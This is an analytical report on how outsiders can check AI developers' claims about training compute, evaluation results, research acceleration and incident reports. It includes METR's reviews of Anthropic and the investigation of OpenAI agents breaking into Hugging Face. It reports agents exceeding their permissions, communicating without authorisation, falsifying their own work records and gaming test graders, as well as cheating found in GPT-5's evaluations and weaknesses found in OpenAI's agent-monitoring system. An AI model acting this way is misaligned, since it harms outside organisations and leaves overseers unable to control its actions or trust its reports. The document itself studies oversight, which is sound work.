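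A data centre could make some chips physically unsuitable for large training runs instead of tracking every job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests grouping chips into small pods with slow connections to the outside, so that the pods can't share updates fast enough to train one large model. This might suit chips used only to serve customers. A developer that trains large models would still need fast connections for its other chips, and those chips would need full accounting.

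*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers six layers of verification, but only for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Most of its options don't necessarily work for smaller projects. The main run in the example is easily big enough for these methods. The later reinforcement learning would need only 1,000 chips for about 77 days, so they might miss it, even though it counts towards the total under both laws.

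### What do accountants already check?

The closest thing to formal assurance on training compute is probably assurance on the electricity that data centres use. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* of 22 June 2026 gives limited assurance on 2025 figures for greenhouse gas emissions, energy and water from Alphabet, Google's parent company. These include 42.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity for data centres. The report does not cover training compute, the number of chips or the energy used to train any particular model.

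An assured electricity total for the whole company can't confirm the computing power used in a single training run. By Epoch AI's formula, 30,000 H100 chips with their servers and cooling draw about 41 megawatts, so the example run would use about 99,000 MWh over 100 days. That is 0.23% of the electricity Alphabet's data centres used in 2025. Alphabet's total could omit such a run entirely and probably still be free of material error. Alphabet also estimates some consumption from floor area where it has no bills or meter readings.

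Alphabet developed its own criteria for one of its figures, the share of its electricity that it procured from renewable sources. It reports 100% because it counts renewable electricity bought in one part of the world against consumption in another. In a regional table in the same report, Alphabet allocates renewable electricity equal to only 15% of its consumption in Asia Pacific. Ernst & Young's clean conclusion covers both figures. Alphabet explains its method openly, but a reader who saw only the 100% figure would get a much better impression than one who read the table.

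Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) contains a limited assurance report by Deloitte, dated 9 July 2026, on figures for the year to June 2025. The assurance covers emissions, energy, water, waste, packaging and land protection. Microsoft also publishes the electricity consumption of individual data-centre locations. Those figures would be more useful for checking a training run, but Deloitte did not review them.

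Microsoft's managers select or develop the criteria. The company reports total emissions of 21.1 million tonnes under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard, and 20.3 million under a version that includes some of its own rules, such as one that lets it subtract the effect of certificates for cleaner aviation fuel. Deloitte's clean conclusion covers both totals, and Deloitte warns in its report that other acceptable methods could have produced materially different amounts.

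Developers also publish figures for the energy a chatbot uses to answer a single question. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. The Ernst & Young report does not include that figure, and ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* reports that Google acknowledged nobody had independently verified it. The estimate also leaves out training, which Mistral, a French developer, included in environmental data it published at about the same time.

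Altman said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This isn't directly comparable with Google's figure, which is a median and so doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If 90 prompts used 0.24 watt-hours each and ten long ones used 5 each, the median would be 0.24 but the average would be about 0.72. A company with that mix of prompts would report about a third as much energy per prompt if it used the median instead of the average.

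No well-known published assurance conclusion covers a developer's training compute, although a less prominent one may exist. METR has privately seen some of Anthropic's compute data, but that is different from a public conclusion on a stated figure. An accounting firm with the right engineers could probably give such a conclusion for a single declared run, using the Commission's counting rules as criteria and cloud providers' bills as outside evidence. Concluding that a developer had stayed below a threshold would be much harder, because it would require accounting for all of the developer's compute.

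## How independent are outside checks of developers' evaluation results?

Outsiders can check a test score more directly than a training compute total, because they can rerun the test. But people use "external evaluation" for three kinds of work, and only one involves rerunning the developer's tests.

| Kind of check | What the outsider does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
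| New tests | Tests the model with its own tasks and methods | Abilities and weaknesses that the developer overlooked | Problems in versions of the model that the outsider can't use |
| Repeated tests | Runs the developer's test again on the same model | Invented scores, and mistakes in running or marking the test | Flaws in the test itself |
| Argument review | Reads the developer's case and the evidence for it | Gaps in the reasoning, neglected risks, misread data | False or incomplete data from the developer |

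An evaluator that designs its own tests is the most likely to find problems the developer never looked for, but it may still need the developer's help to interpret the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. One worry was that the model might hide its abilities by doing badly on purpose. After using AI to review the model's reasoning, METR judged this unlikely but found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Despite its name, the checklist provided OpenAI's own statements rather than an assurance conclusion.

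Repeating a test is the best way to catch a wrong score. Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into practice computer networks in 120 of 200 attempts (60%). If an outsider repeats the test and counts 130 successes (65%), the gap could easily be chance. If the outsider counts 150 (75%), chance is a poor explanation, and the outsider should ask whether the developer tested a weaker version of the model. But if the developer included only well-defended networks, both teams could get 60%, and both results would understate the danger to an ordinary hospital.

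Only an argument review covers the step from results to a conclusion, for instance from "the model failed these tasks" to "the model cannot do our researchers' jobs". METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly argument reviews. They resemble assurance because METR gives a written opinion on Anthropic's claims, but they are not assurance engagements, and METR gives neither limited nor reasonable assurance.

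### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (28 October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the models that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with that estimate. Anthropic had shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR knew what readers of the public version would not see.

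In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised version it received on 3 March, and explained in an appendix how the two reviews differed. This is unusually open, because readers can see METR's opinion of Anthropic's original argument. When a financial auditor persuades a client to correct its draft accounts, readers normally see only the corrected figures.

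METR's review in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR's own research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

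A small survey leaves a lot of uncertainty even if everyone gives the same answer. Suppose Anthropic had asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and all of them had said no. The share of all employees who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative. In a small survey, the person who did not answer could be the only one who would have said yes. METR had seen additional non-public material, but a reviewer who saw only Anthropic's summary would probably have missed the mistake.

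Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research. METR's most important objection was probably that AI could speed up AI research substantially well before then. Rechecking the survey would not have revealed this gap in the argument.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, even though Anthropic had not published enough evidence to support that conclusion. METR relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. But some of this evidence emerged only after the model's release, too late for the review to influence the release decision. The lack of public reports is also fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated part of its research might keep quiet about it.

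METR again wrote a second review, this time of changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public report.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

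On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents on how much AI was already speeding up AI research, a question it had raised in May. The question matters for safety because dangerous abilities could appear with little warning if each model helps build the next one faster. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares Anthropic's August statements on the subject with what METR had learned.

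METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's employees. The team's time adds up to roughly 27 weeks of work for one person. This project was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluators and began before Anthropic announced them.

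Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models (benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models), measurements from several stages of training, data on training compute and forecasts for future models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

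METR's assessment falls between rerunning Anthropic's tests and reviewing the company's argument. METR analyzed Anthropic's data itself and could have found an error in the calculations, but it could not rerun a test on an unreleased model to check a score.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check while the work was under way, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but METR's assessment does not show whether the company devotes as much to safety as it claims.

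METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Under the accountants' code, a possible job with a client is a self-interest threat, and an independent review is a common safeguard. A reviewer could more easily spot a slanted calculation than a question the team member chose not to ask.

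### How much faster was Anthropic improving its models?

METR's main measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI designed the index, but METR used Anthropic's own version, called AECI. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

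Brinsa explains that the confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models in the analysis. With different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, the estimate can be as low as 1.1, which would mean very little had changed, or as high as 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), describes the same checks more reassuringly, saying that almost every version of the analysis still showed progress at about twice the old rate. Both descriptions can be right if the extreme results came from a few versions.

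The estimate also depends on the baseline, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

For example, suppose the index for Anthropic's models rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If scores late in the earlier period were too low and the true rate was 13.6 points a year, the ratio would be 1.4. Recent progress would be just as fast, but it would have sped up by less.

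Anthropic's unreleased models also affected the answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He says the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's own documents. METR thought these models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Outsiders could not have included the internal models without Anthropic's permission.

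METR combined the scores with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most but not all of the team agreed.

The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because the index relies on tasks with checkable answers. A model might get much better at fixing software with a clear fault without getting much better at deciding which research idea to pursue, so the index could overstate its overall progress. The index could also understate progress. METR found signs that it had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects, and many of Anthropic's benchmarks had become nearly too easy to distinguish one strong model from another.

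METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

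A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole job would take about half the original time (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.5). For example, an engineer may write the code for an experiment in an afternoon and then wait a week for the results.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
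| 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth |
| 1.1–2.9 | The same ratio under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The ratio when the analysis includes all developers' models |
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible | METR's overall judgement, using evidence that readers can't see |
| About 12 | Employees' average estimate of the gain in their own productivity |

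### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this claim to investors. Brinsa explains that Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

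METR made its own calculation from the private figures and found an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR thought Anthropic's public statement would have been more informative if it had said "roughly two" instead of "less than two". The statement was true of the central estimate, but it would also have been true of an estimate of 1.1.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small compared with the uncertainty. If the error in the 1.97 estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so it would have put the chance lower. Even so, readers of the public report could not have known that the company considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

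Anthropic had a reason to care whether the figure was above or below 2. Rodriguez explains that the company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. A small difference can therefore be material, just as a 2% error in training compute can be if it moves a model across a legal threshold.

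The exact wording of such a threshold also matters. If Anthropic makes two years of progress in one year and AI accounts for 80% of the extra year, the total pace has doubled, but AI's contribution alone would have raised it to only 1.8 years of progress per year. A company that wrote its own threshold could apply either reading unless it had chosen one in advance.

In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that the company seemed to have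 crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying that policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in its latest filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed the line, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

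This supports METR's judgement that Anthropic was close to the line in the summer. It doesn't prove that the July models had crossed it, because Anthropic kept training better models afterwards. It also doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind. Companies have their own reasons to be careful in such a filing, since investors can sue over misleading statements.

METR's criticism of the August report is good evidence that it was not simply trying to please Anthropic, because the company gained nothing obvious from hearing that it had understated the acceleration. The finding of faster progress is weaker evidence because it partly suited Anthropic. Its chief executive had argued in September that AI was accelerating its own development, and the company was about to sell shares to investors, who might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

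### Readers cannot check METR's evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

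METR had the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended significantly on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see, for example, that the estimate of AI's contribution relies partly on hidden evidence, but they can't judge the quality of that evidence.

McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

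The second reason is a serious one. If a new training method doubles the pace of progress at one company, publishing it could double the pace at five, and METR's concern is that progress may become too fast to control. But the argument is stronger for removing technical details than for removing totals, because a rival could learn much more from a description of the method than from a statement that better methods explained a third of the acceleration. Only someone who had read the full report could say how often Anthropic removed such totals.

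An objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, reported by Rodriguez, illustrates the problem. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If 5 of the 19 points in the earlier example came from that jump, the underlying pace would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. Ord also gets 1.4 from the real scores. METR's comparison with all developers gives the same figure, but by different reasoning.

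Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply may well be correct, but Ord can't examine the redacted evidence and respond to it.

Outsiders can still check part of the work. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced. His check is useful because he chose it himself and started out sceptical. It can't establish how much of the acceleration came from AI, since the best evidence on that is inside Anthropic.

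Even if readers trust METR's honesty, another honest expert could read the full report and reach a different estimate. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. In Gujarat, a second team returned to the same chimneys, so researchers could compare the two sets of readings. Readers of METR's assessment have only one team's judgement of the redacted evidence, and METR says they have to rely on that judgement much more than would be ideal.

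### Limits of time and access

METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It eventually found no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would hold back progress within the next 12 months, but it warned that it could have missed something. If the work had ended after five weeks, METR might have honestly published a different answer. Whoever sets the length of an engagement can therefore influence the result without interfering in the work.

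Other reviews have been much less thorough. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. The three METR researchers had no other records in which to find any incident that Anthropic might have left out of that version. They disclosed this limit at the start of the review. Anthropic had hired them before it announced its newer terms of access.

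Anthropic could also have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. This is reassuring about that review, but less so about reviews under a veto in general, because readers see only those the developer allows. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and developers block half of the critical ones. Six of the eight published reviews would then be favourable, or 75% instead of 60%, and evaluators could truthfully state in every published review that the developer had redacted nothing.

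Someone other than a manager can request a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so when the report came out, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

Outside evaluators who look for weaknesses in safeguards can miss them if they have too little time. Suppose that one in 100 tricks gets past a model's safety filter. An evaluator who tries 100 tricks has a 37% chance of finding none that work (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who tries 300 has a 5% chance. A malicious user with months to spare could try thousands. A finding that no trick worked is therefore of little use unless the evaluator also reports how long it tried and what help the developer gave.

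If the evaluator finds a way past the safeguards, the developer will usually fix the fault, so the product people use will differ from the one the evaluator tested. The British government's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers for its income, but it still needs them to provide the right version of the model at the right time.

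METR and Redwood Research ran into a similar limit at OpenAI. In a three-week exercise, they found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. The exercise covered the system as it was on and before 21 July, so it is good evidence that the monitoring had weaknesses then, but only OpenAI's word supports the claim about the fixes.

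A developer could solve much of this problem by inviting the evaluator back for a few days to retry the same attacks. This would cost little compared with the original exercise, and a vulnerability is easier to recheck than a judgement about acceleration. The evaluator would also need to look for new weaknesses, because a filter that blocks the original attack may let through a slight variation.

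Reports on fast-changing systems also go out of date. Anthropic's August report covered its position on 15 July, and METR published its review 16 weeks later. In the meantime, The Indian Express reports, Anthropic finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and one in September or October. METR's assessment included data on these models, but its judgement that catastrophic risk was low applied to the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

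## Can an outsider tell whether a developer's incident reports are complete?

An outsider can often confirm that a reported incident happened, but would find it much harder to confirm that the developer left none out. A second team can rerun a test to check a score, and a cloud provider's bills show the most compute that training could have used. No comparable record shows how many incidents a developer should have reported.

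To confirm that a reported incident is real, an assurer starts from the developer's list of incidents and looks for evidence, such as emails that staff sent at the time. This check cannot reveal a missing incident. To test completeness, the assurer has to start from evidence outside the list, such as a complaint from a company whose computers an AI agent broke into, and look for the matching entry.

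An incident can be missing from a developer's reports because nobody noticed it, because somebody noticed it but didn't record it, or because the developer decided it fell outside the definition of an incident. Suppose monitoring software catches 70% of incidents and staff log 80% of those. The log then contains 56% of all incidents, but an assurer who reads only the log can't work out either percentage.

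A low incident count can reflect safer models or weaker monitoring. A developer that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents, even if its models behave no worse. If customers treat the count as a safety score, the developer with the weakest monitoring may look the safest.

### What must developers report?

| | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
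| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

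Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53's definition, which appears in the legal database Counsel Stack, covers these four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
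- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke deception doesn't count.

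The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same list. The first three kinds of incident on it require harm, so if an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company without hurting anyone, the developer may have to report it only if the deception rule applies.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested these definitions. A deputy director at California's emergency office told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. LawAI, which studies the law on AI, considers it "far from clear" whether the California, New York or Illinois rules would require a report.

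Whether the deception rule covers this case is debatable. Agents tried to falsify records of their own work, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They mostly targeted the automated system that marked their test. One lawyer could call that deception against the developer, because the developer ran the system, while another could call it cheating in an exam.

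According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53's reports are meant to track severe or high-risk events promptly. Leaving out most incidents that cause no harm could keep a state office from being overwhelmed by reports of minor misbehaviour, but it also excludes many near misses that could warn the office before somebody gets hurt. By contrast, three of the four triggers in a bill in Congress require no harm, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

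The EU's Code of Practice might well have covered the break-in. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, starting when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

How an incident is defined can greatly change the count. Suppose a developer's agents exceed their instructions 100 times in a year. In 30 of these cases they reach computers outside the company, and in six of those 30 they break into one. In one of the six, an agent also tricks the developer's monitoring system. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is small.

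| What the developer counts | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Any unauthorised action by an agent | 100 |
| Unauthorised contact with outside computers | 30 |
| Break-ins at other organisations | 6 |
| Critical safety incidents under SB 53 | 1 or 0, depending on whether the trick showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A developer also has to decide what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face over several days. Most people would call that one incident, but a developer that counted each agent separately would report 700. An assurer needs the developer's counting rule in writing before it can compare the developer's count with anyone else's.

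### What if nobody notices for two months?

All of these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. New York's is the hardest to delay, because New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. The developer can't gain time by putting off its formal conclusion, although the deadline doesn't start if it has seen no sign of an incident.

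An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred in June 2026. It was discovered in August, and notice was given in September. Under a rule like California's, the 15-day reporting period would have started in August. An assurer who examined an incident log in July could have found every known incident in it and still missed this one.

Slow discovery makes recent periods look safer than they were. Suppose a developer has ten incidents a month and discovers each one two months later. A count for January to June, published on 30 June, would show 40 incidents instead of 60. The developer could fix this by publishing updated totals for earlier periods, and an assurer could compare these with the original counts to see how many incidents are usually missing at first.

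### Does anyone check the reports?

California's emergency office must review the reports that developers send, and New York's new office will have the same duty. Neither state's law requires the office or an outside assurer to search for incidents that a developer left out. The EU's rules don't require independent assurance that incident reports are complete either, although the European Commission can demand information from developers.

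Both states let members of the public report incidents, which could give officials a second list to compare with the developer's, but the offices aren't required to review these reports. Employees can also warn the authorities under California's whistleblower rules, though the dismissals at OpenAI may have made some of them more cautious.

Outsiders will find it difficult to check whether a developer's incident reports are complete. SB 53, in Counsel Stack's copy, exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information from them every year, and New York will follow a year later. Secrecy protects security details and may encourage developers to be frank, but a company that suffered a break-in won't be able to tell from a yearly total whether the developer reported it.

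New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for later ones. If an unreported incident had a 10% chance of coming to light, the expected fine for a first failure would be at most $100,000. For a company about to launch a product, bad publicity could easily cost more than that, so the fine alone is a weak reason to report.

### Estimating the missing incidents

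Biologists count the fish in a lake with a method that also works for incidents. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If 40% of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

Suppose a developer logs 40 incidents in a year. An assurer looks for incidents independently, using complaints from other companies, interviews with staff and network records, and finds 30. Twelve are on both lists. The developer's log therefore contained 12 of the assurer's 30, or 40%. If it contained the same share of all incidents, the total is

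40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so the estimate implies that another 42 are on neither list and that the developer's log is missing 60.

The figure of 100 incidents is only an estimate, and the assurer could not responsibly report it as an exact count. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples gives 97, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129. Even the bottom of that range is far above 40, so the assurer would have good grounds to reject a claim that the log was complete.

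The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. This fails if both lists rely on the same monitoring. Suppose there really were 100 incidents but the developer's software could detect only 50 of them. The developer logs 40 of those 50. The assurer searches the same software's records and finds 30. On average, 24 incidents will be on both lists, and the estimate will be

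40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The assurer has estimated only the number of incidents that the software could detect. The other 50 could not appear on either list, so the estimate is half the true total. In the worst case, the assurer takes all 30 of its incidents from the developer's own log. All 30 then match, and the formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 30 = 40. This equals the number of incidents in the log, so the log appears complete.

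The estimate can also be too high. If the developer mostly notices problems on its own computers while the assurer hears mostly from outside victims, the lists will overlap less than chance would predict. If only six incidents matched, the formula would give 200. Missed matches have the same effect. A developer's "credential misuse, 4 May" and a victim's "strange logins in early May" could be the same event, and an assurer who missed three such matches would estimate 133 instead of 100. If the assurer counts near misses and the developer doesn't, many of the supposed omissions will be differences in definition.

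The second list should come from sources that don't rely on the developer's monitoring, and both lists should use the same definition of an incident and cover the same dates. The method also needs a reasonable number of incidents, so it would be useless for a category with only one or two a year. SB 53's critical safety incidents are probably such a category.

An assurer can also test the monitoring by staging harmless incidents without warning the staff who should catch them. If the developer logs 14 of 20 staged incidents, its detection rate is about 70%, so a log of 40 real incidents suggests that about 57 occurred. This estimate could be too low, because real incidents may be harder to catch than staged ones, particularly if an agent is trying to avoid notice.

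### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is probably the best-documented outside check of an AI incident. The investigators answered agreed questions about that one incident. They did not carry out an assurance engagement or give a conclusion on how many incidents OpenAI had.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, shortly before the investigation, METR had called for developers to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases. METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of the investigation on 29 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood, working under a contract with METR, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

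They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free, according to METR's full report (2026), which has the same title as Greenblatt's summary. They used the models to analyse the evidence, so the free access was closer to covering their expenses than to giving them income. It still meant that OpenAI supplied both the records and the tools for reading them.

The team examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for data. It also couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and made it unavailable to its own researchers too.

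OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It had reasons for both dates, which it linked to an early security breach and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But by its own account, agents had been communicating without permission since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The team did not investigate these events. The agreement also left out several other subjects:

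- whether similar incidents had happened before;
- whether the same group of agents had attacked anyone else;
- how much harm the intrusion had done to security;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were any good.

A reader can therefore learn a lot about this attack from the report but can't use it to judge whether OpenAI's list of incidents is complete. The investigators also didn't check OpenAI's separate report on the attack or see it before publication.

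METR's team tested whether its own evidence was complete. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps in a draft report, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a much broader set. The team then chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each had been written. It concluded that its transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the team thought it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

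This is the right direction for a completeness test, because it starts from the messages and looks for the matching transcripts. But OpenAI supplied both, which weakens the test. The main collection of messages also didn't cover every place where agents had communicated, though the investigators thought the missing places contained only a small minority of the communication.

The agents themselves may have altered some of the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that agents had made as experiments. The investigators found no large or successful attempt to rewrite the records and thought one unlikely, but they couldn't rule it out. An assurer therefore has to consider possible tampering by the agents as well as by the firm's managers.

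The transcripts were so long that the team gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis. Another company's model would have been better for at least part of the work, although OpenAI might have refused to let confidential records leave its systems.

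A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The criticism is fair about the investigation's scope but less fair about the evidence within that scope, since OpenAI twice extended the visit and provided data it could have withheld.

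### California's count of more than 80

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI has publicly disclosed or outside researchers have found.

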